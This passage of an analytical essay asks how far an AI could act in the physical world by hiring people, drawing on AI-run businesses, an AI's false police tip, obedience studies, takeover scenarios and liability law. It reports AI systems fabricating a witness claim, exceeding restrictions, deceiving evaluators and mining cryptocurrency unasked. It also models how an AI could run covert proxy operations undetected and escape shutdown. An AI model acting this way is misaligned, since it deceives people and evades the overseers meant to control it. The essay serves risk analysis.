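The shop has made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. A headline on Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes it as having no customers and losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks it has no clear purpose except to advertise Andon Labs. He may be right about the motive, but the shop does employ people and pay them wages.

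Many of Luna's mistakes came from dealing with a place it could not visit. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. When two doctors came to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and had not authorized the employee on duty to take payment. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

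Keeping track of many people at once also seems difficult for AI agents. Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send requests to another of its agents, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. A seller on Hydra had to track dozens of couriers and packages, and could not have used records like Vendo's to identify which courier was stealing. Newer AI models may well be better at this.

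### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The company again found the premises and the starting capital, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract, designed the menu and hired baristas. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona had worked out without being told that it needed someone to make the coffee. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, saw the advertisement on 1 April and thought it was a joke, but took the job after a 30-minute interview with the AI.

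Mona also applied to the police for a permit to put seats outside, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. It included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit. It could apply without a person doing so on its behalf because the online service did not require BankID, Sweden's usual electronic identification, which an AI does not have.

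The baristas could correct only some of Mona's errors. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

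These baristas knew what the café was for and wanted it to work, so they spoke up. An unwitting proxy would have had less reason to speak up, and a proxy in a crime might have stayed silent to get paid. An AI that makes this many mistakes about the physical world therefore needs people who understand the goal, but in a crime those people can expose the plan.

The café has spent most of its starting budget. It began with more than $21,000 and spent much of that on setting up, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. A few weeks after opening, it had taken just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that on many days running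 the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

An AI running either business would have had to close it if the earnings had been its only income. This matters because getting money is the first step, and neither agent has yet shown that it can pay its proxies from what they help it earn. The comparison with criminals is not quite fair, since a small independent café may fail under any manager and theft is often more profitable than running a café.

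### A false tip to the police

Willison objects that Mona's experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona tried to cancel an order. Institutions such as police forces act on what strangers tell them, so an AI can sometimes affect the physical world through them without hiring anybody.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described the murder and had a form for submitting information. The model wrote that it might be able to help and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's report, notes that the page contained no description of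 the killer.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms. The model made up the form's contents while trying to complete its task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead the police.

The tip had no effect because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and informed the police the following week. The police called the delay unacceptable.

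Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incident alongside other kinds of unintended action, such as running commands on other people's servers and getting round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

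If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent hours looking for an imaginary witness. They would have been unwitting proxies, like officers sent to a house by a false emergency call. Sending a tip takes little effort and can be done entirely remotely, but its reach is narrow because police follow their own procedures and the sender can't choose what they do with it.

### Do people follow unethical orders from an AI?

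Luna and Mona asked people to do ordinary work, so their cases don't show whether people would do something wrong for an AI. Most of the evidence on that comes from low-stakes experiments.

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. People were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The first experiment suggested that this was partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI, and two others tested that explanation by varying how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. The fourth experiment found the same reluctance when participants had money at stake. The difference also varied with age and general tendency to comply.

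Advice from an AI seems to work about as well as advice from a person. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die roll they reported, so lying earned them more. Those who first read advice encouraging them to lie did so more often, whether an AI or a human had written it. Telling them the author was an AI made no difference. Advice may work better than an order because it gives people an excuse for something they already want to do, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

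Robots have had mixed results in getting people to obey them. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had 27 people rename computer files, a deliberately boring task, and urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. Twelve of the 14 people who took orders from a human kept going to the end, compared with six of the 13 who took them from a small robot. Ten years later, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński put a robot in charge of a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which participants believe they are giving someone electric shocks. About 90 percent obeyed to the end, the same share as with a human in charge.

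The robot studies probably overstate what a remote AI could achieve. The robot was in the room, and participants knew a university had put it there, so many may have trusted the university to prevent real harm. Someone who gets a message from an unknown account has no such reassurance.

The reluctance that Lanz and colleagues found also disappears if people don't know they are dealing with an AI. RentAHuman labelled nearly every poster as human, Luna disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked, and GPT-4 lied when the TaskRabbit worker asked. The phone fraudsters in Russia showed that a principal doesn't need the average person to obey, and an AI can send messages more cheaply than a room full of callers can.

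### Have criminals used AI to direct proxies?

There seems to be no public case of criminals leaving an AI to recruit and direct the people who carried out a physical crime. The nearest examples are RentAHuman posts seeking fraudulent accounts and stand-ins for job interviews. Some of the worst came through the ordinary website, and Mehta and Deshkumar attribute them to human operators. These people were apparently using a marketplace for AI agents as another job board. North Korean IT workers have apparently used AI to answer interview questions, but they still need Americans to host their laptops.

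Criminals may not have needed much help with recruitment. Privet Bot could already reach a large audience with one advertisement, and writing to the few who replied took little effort. Such recruiters lacked a way to make a stranger competent and loyal, and a chatbot does not obviously provide one. Safety training is another obstacle. Vendo refused when the Fortune journalists asked it for firearms, and it also rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, presented as official approval. A criminal would have to get round such refusals or find a model that does not refuse.

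The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A recruit who has only seen messages from an account could not tell whether a person or an AI wrote them, and neither could police who seized the recruit's phone. The police would probably find out only by catching the principal or getting records from the AI company.

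## How far could an AI extend its reach through hired people?

No AI is known to have directed a physical crime through hired people, so any estimate of how far one could reach has to rely on theory and on what people have achieved by hiring others. Those who expect an AI to reach far argue that it can get money, use the money to hire people, and gain power by hiring enough of them. The human cases support the first two claims fairly well, but the third much less.

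### The argument for large reach

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI may start to gather money and other resources even if nobody told it to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them (*Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Clearer Thinking podcast interview, 2025). Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

An AI might receive money as a gift, earn it or steal it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that the bot planned to spend some of the money on computing and use some to "pay some humans to help me out". The gift would have covered both fees disclosed in the Leyton case. Krook describes an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba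 that began mining cryptocurrency on a server during its training without being asked. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) discusses a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents post, and asks what would happen once people gave such agents their own currency.

Money can buy small amounts of labour. Research cited in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary job site, involved abusive work such as opening accounts in bulk. People solved CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. Human buyers could pay for such work long before AI agents could.

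The step from hiring labour to gaining power is more speculative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose "cognitive superpowers" would let it quickly generate wealth, manipulate people and design advanced weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who summarises Bostrom's view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), thinks AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people if there were enough AIs.

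He assumes that training an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

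These copies would need computers that humans could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for an "AI headquarters". Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice the danger.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tell a similar story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The Spectator's summary, an AI named Sable escapes, gathers willing servants in "AI cults", funds organised crime, and builds a robotics and bioweapons laboratory in a remote barn. Sable gets the money for the barn from a person it manipulates through gambling wins.

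In these stories, hired people matter mostly at the beginning, before robots take over the physical work. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible intermediate stage in which superintelligent AIs coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. The argument therefore requires a group of hired people, though not a huge workforce, to build something substantial and keep it running until machines can replace them.

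### Published doubts

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else. In a debate about advanced AI, he and Yudkowsky discussed UberTool, an imaginary company that expects its costs to fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson said that to convince an investor this had even a tiny chance of happening, the company would need something as important as the invention of animal or human brains.

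An AI that could do any remote job might meet that standard. But its rivals would probably have similar AIs and compete with it for customers, workers and buildings. Karnofsky replies that competition offers no protection if the AIs cooperate against humans. He assumes such cooperation from the start, so his argument concerns a huge, coordinated population of AIs and is little evidence of what one AI with a bank account could do.

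Others question how much influence intelligence brings. One view in the comments on The Argument, an online magazine, was that better planners, such as many academics, don't necessarily get their way. The opposing view was that intelligence isn't decisive among people because they differ too little in it, but an AI's lead could be much larger. The proxy cases give the sceptics some support. Yaroslav Mikhailov, who directed the Russian parcel plot, had an intelligence service behind him, but his courier still got lost in an apartment complex.

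Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to the end of August 2026. They found stronger evidence that AI agents had gained new ways to act than evidence that the agents could finish jobs reliably, recover from mistakes and have their results checked independently. Some of the low scores they cite come from early tests of AI agents and are badly out of date. Their concern about checking is more lasting, because an AI that hires someone to paint a shopfront usually has to rely on what the painter sends, whereas it can run a program it has written to see whether it works.

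Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, including most of those listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, focus on how AI systems develop and what they would want. Their arguments leave open how much an AI that wanted power could do through people.

### What changes at each step

AI helps with some of the six steps of a proxy operation much more than with others.

Money is probably not the main obstacle for small operations, since hired people often work for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. But a bank account normally requires a legal identity, which an AI does not have. It can use cryptocurrency instead, or get a person to open the account and rely on that person's honesty.

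AI changes recruitment more than any other step. The fraudsters who talked Russians into setting fires sometimes spent days on one victim. An AI could give that much attention to thousands of people at once, in any language, and could imitate an official or a relative. But it would still be recruiting from the same population, so if few people in a town would burn down a warehouse for money, contacting ten times as many residents would mostly produce more refusals and more reports to the police.

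An AI can also give instructions more easily. The Islamic State's remote coaches overlooked an airline's weight limit and couldn't inspect a bomb that later failed. An AI that watched through a recruit's phone could notice some mistakes and answer questions at any hour. Rodriguez's example of coached construction workers is a good challenge to the idea that an AI can't change what a recruit can do. Coaching should help most when people fail because they don't know what to do next. It would have helped Zhumagul Kurbanova less, because she lost her nerve at the door of a recruitment office and dropped her bottle.

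An AI could compare thousands of photographs and complaints to find out which courier was stealing, as sellers on Hydra did on a smaller scale. It would have no advantage over a human in checking a result that nobody can photograph. A video sent to prove that a job was done can also become evidence, as it did after the Leyton fire, whether a human or an AI receives it.

An AI would face much the same problem with payment as an anonymous person. A recruit has no more reason to trust it to pay, and may have less if it admits to being an AI. A deposit held by a marketplace would reassure the recruit but also give the marketplace a chance to stop the job.

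After an arrest, an AI could pass everything it knew about the operation to another copy of itself. Police can still seize the computers it runs on, as German police seized Hydra's servers. A company that provides the AI can also close the account and read the logs.

AI can replace much of the staff who work online. Krook cites hackers who used Anthropic's Claude model in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, which would once have taken a whole team. That operation needed nobody at the victims' buildings. In a physical job, the proxy still has to obtain any materials and go to the site, past the same cameras and witnesses as before.

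### The model with an AI in charge

The five-step project model gives a rough estimate of these changes' effects. As before, *p* is each recruit's chance of completing their step, and *q* is their chance of exposing the project.

The table reworks the original example under the assumptions that better selection and coaching would raise *p* to 0.5 and that defenders who used AI might double *q*. All the numbers are illustrative.

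| Assumption | *p* | *q* | People hired per step | Success without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 at once | 11% |
| The AI hires far more people | 0.3 | 0.05 | 20 at once | 0.6% |
| The AI selects and coaches people better | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 at once | 26% |
| The same, but defenders expose twice as many | 0.5 | 0.10 | 3 at once | 11% |
| The AI hires one at a time | 0.3 | 0.05 | No limit | 45% |
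| The AI hires one at a time and coaches them better | 0.5 | 0.05 | No limit | 61% |

An AI that uses its extra capacity to hire more people for the same project does much worse, because somebody almost certainly exposes it. It gains more by patiently replacing each recruit who fails, which takes little effort. On average, it would need about 17 people to complete all five steps if nobody exposed the project. This assumes that the job can wait, that the AI quickly learns when someone has failed, and that a failure does not put the target on guard. A patient human could do the same, but would have to spend months on it.

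Extra capacity also helps an AI that runs several separate projects. If each has an 11 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 70 percent. This assumes the projects are independent. If they share recruits or accounts, one arrest could expose them all. Running many projects would suit a principal who wants fires anywhere in Europe, but not one who needs a particular factory built.

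### Five tiers of physical reach

The estimates below are for an AI that plans about as well as a capable human organiser and has $100,000 and a year to spend. It is willing to break the law, but it can hire only strangers and has no company, ally or state to help it. The percentages are judgments based on the human cases, not measured success rates.

| Tier | Best human precedent | Chance of success | Confidence in the estimate |
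|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful errands | Russians in St Petersburg hired Americans for political rallies in 2016 | 99% | High |
| Theft and smuggling | A reshipping site moved 5,996 parcels through 881 mules in nine months | 80% | Medium |
| Scattered arson or violence | An account named EL got Roman Lavrynovych to set three fires within five days | 70% for a serious fire, 10% for killing a chosen person | Medium |
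| A lasting organisation with premises and staff | Christina Chapman hosted more than 90 laptops over three years for people she met online | 15% | Low |
| Control of industry or armed force | None was fully remote. Rawa Majid ran Foxtrot from Turkey, but had led it before he left Sweden | Below 1% | Low |

For theft, success means moving only about a hundred stolen items. The estimate isn't higher because the reshipping sites also needed stolen cards and someone near Moscow to sell the goods. An AI could buy the cards, but it would have to rely on strangers to receive and sell the goods, and they could easily keep them.

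Arson is easier to arrange than its seriousness suggests, since even Besa Mafia's operator apparently managed it. The same site failed to produce any killings, which is one reason the estimate for murder is much lower.

Success in the fourth tier means that at least ten people work together at the same premises for most of a year. Chapman's case is the closest fully remote precedent, but she worked in her own home. Andon Market and the scam compounds have premises and staff, but they rely on trusted people nearby.

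Fully remote actors have arranged scattered violence and run large networks of people who each work alone, such as money mules, drug couriers and laptop hosts. There is no clear case on record of one creating a lasting organisation in which strangers run a building together for someone none of them has met.

Control of industry or armed force is well beyond that. The estimate covers only one AI hiring strangers, so it doesn't contradict Karnofsky, who imagines hundreds of millions of AIs, some of them already operating robots and weapons. No human case is similar enough to his scenario to be used to estimate its probability.

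### Could the human cases be misleading?

The principals in these cases were often poor planners. A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes and could find simpler plans. In the model, cutting the project from five steps to three raises the best chance of success from 11 to 27 percent with the same recruits. Soares argues in Clearer Thinking that a superintelligent AI would recognise when people were testing it and hide the problem until they could no longer stop it.

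AI agents have already shown some ability to deceive. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes findings by the UK AI Security Institute that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online and engaged in a good deal of deception, though they didn't hide it well enough to keep the institute from finding out. No human principal has been as capable as the AI Soares describes, so the human cases can't show what that AI could achieve. They do suggest that planning can allow for foreseeable problems, such as a courier getting lost, but helps least when the AI needs information nobody has collected, such as what is behind an unopened door.

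A more immediate reason to think the estimates are too low is that lawful companies can hire more easily than criminals. Most of the human cases are crimes, which honest and skilled people seldom sign up for. A company can advertise openly, check references, pay through a bank and sue a contractor who takes the money and disappears. Absentee owners run shops and factories through managers they rarely see. If an AI could control a company, the 15 percent estimate for a lasting organisation would be much too low, and the AI could order most of what it wanted from suppliers who had no reason to refuse.

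To get a company, an AI needs at least one person to sign documents and answer to the authorities. That person could be a stranger paid for the use of their name, but their legal control of the company would also let them take its money. Companies also leave a trail of leases, tax returns and invoices, which is a much bigger problem for a company secretly building weapons than for one doing harmless work.

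Someone who wanted the AI to succeed would be a safer choice. A committed ally can hold the bank account, rent the property and look at things for the AI, which moves the operation to level 2. Allies matter most in long projects. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and for each step the AI hires one person after another until someone completes it. If it hires strangers who succeed half the time and expose the project 5 percent of the time, the AI has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing undetected. With allies who succeed 90 percent of the time and expose it 1 percent of the time, the chance is about 57 percent.

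It is hard to say how easily an AI would find such people. Truth Terminal's creator already asks the bot what it wants and tries to carry out its wishes. But enthusiastic helpers aren't always competent, as the Islamic State's remote coaches found. Allies may also change their minds when they learn what the AI plans to do.

Police can't jail an AI, but this matters less than it might seem because most of the fully remote principals in the human cases, including the people behind Privet Bot, were also out of reach. An AI may be more exposed than they are, since the company that runs it can shut it down without a foreign government's help. In Clearer Thinking, Soares objects that the world has not prepared the necessary off switches, and that a sufficiently clever AI would copy itself to other computers first. If it did, it would be roughly as safe as a Russian handler, but its proxies would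 face the same risks as before.

Defenders can use AI too, so the estimates could be too high. A job site could have an AI read every advertisement, and banks could look for patterns across millions of payments. Police could run thousands of fake accomplices like those the FBI used against Islamic State plotters, without needing a person for each. In the model, doubling the rate of exposure cancels the whole gain from better recruits. But this only helps if defenders choose to look, and RentAHuman apparently did not screen its job posts in its first weeks.

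### Who is guilty when an AI gives the orders?

Krook argues that an AI could cause a crime for which nobody is guilty, even if the police can find everyone involved. Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. The AI is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. Its user may not have intended the crime, its developer may not have foreseen it, and the people it hired may not have known about it. This is called a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers can't predict their behavior.

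In one example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has created a pyramid scheme. The agent has used a job site to hire people who set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. None of them has to know that the business is illegal.

A person who did what the agent did would be in serious legal trouble. Under English law, someone who encourages a crime can be guilty of it, and a few words may be enough. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." It also called his plan to kill the Queen wise. Police later arrested him, carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human friend who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

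Krook examines liability in five situations: an AI that goes beyond its instructions, a user who deliberately commits a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of AIs that give each other orders. Each situation involves a user, an AI, a developer and a hired worker, which makes 20 cases to assess. Only the user who deliberately commits a crime is clearly liable. Liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten of the other cases, and there is none in the remaining nine.

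The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because only four of those nine outcomes concern a person or a company. The other five are for the AI itself, which no court can convict. The problem is still serious when an AI acts on its own and its workers are innocent, because then probably nobody is guilty of anything.

Some scholars would close the gap by holding AIs responsible. Krook rejects this as impractical. If a court banned one copy of a model, its user could open another, and a ban on the whole model would also punish everyone who used it lawfully. Another proposal is to group all of a user's AI agents into a legal entity that has its own money and that a court could fine or bankrupt. Krook finds this more promising but doesn't think it removes the need to hold users responsible.

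Krook proposes a new offence for users who deliberately bypass an AI's safety measures, and strict liability for users when the risks are common knowledge. *Strict liability* makes a person responsible for harm even if they didn't intend it and weren't careless. Britain's Animals Act 1971 already applies it to keepers of dangerous animals. The comparison works less well for an AI that has never done anything dangerous, because its user has had no warning. Requiring a human to approve each decision would prevent some of these cases, but an AI may make hundreds of decisions for a single task.

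Krook would make developers strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, much as chemical companies are when they pollute a river. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law does, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to find one guilty employee. These measures would be easier to enforce than most attempts to punish remote principals, because large AI companies have offices and assets that courts can reach. They would be less effective against a model that anyone can download and run in a country that won't cooperate.

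The law might require hired workers to look into suspicious jobs, such as a request to accept a very large transfer. This could make mules and laptop hosts, many of whom ignored obvious warning signs, more careful. Krook would go further and apply strict liability to workers too when a risk is common knowledge. That would shift some of the liability onto the people who know least about the plan and are easiest to arrest. It also wouldn't protect someone like Lo-Letha Hall, the Uber driver in Ohio, who accepted an ordinary request to collect a parcel.
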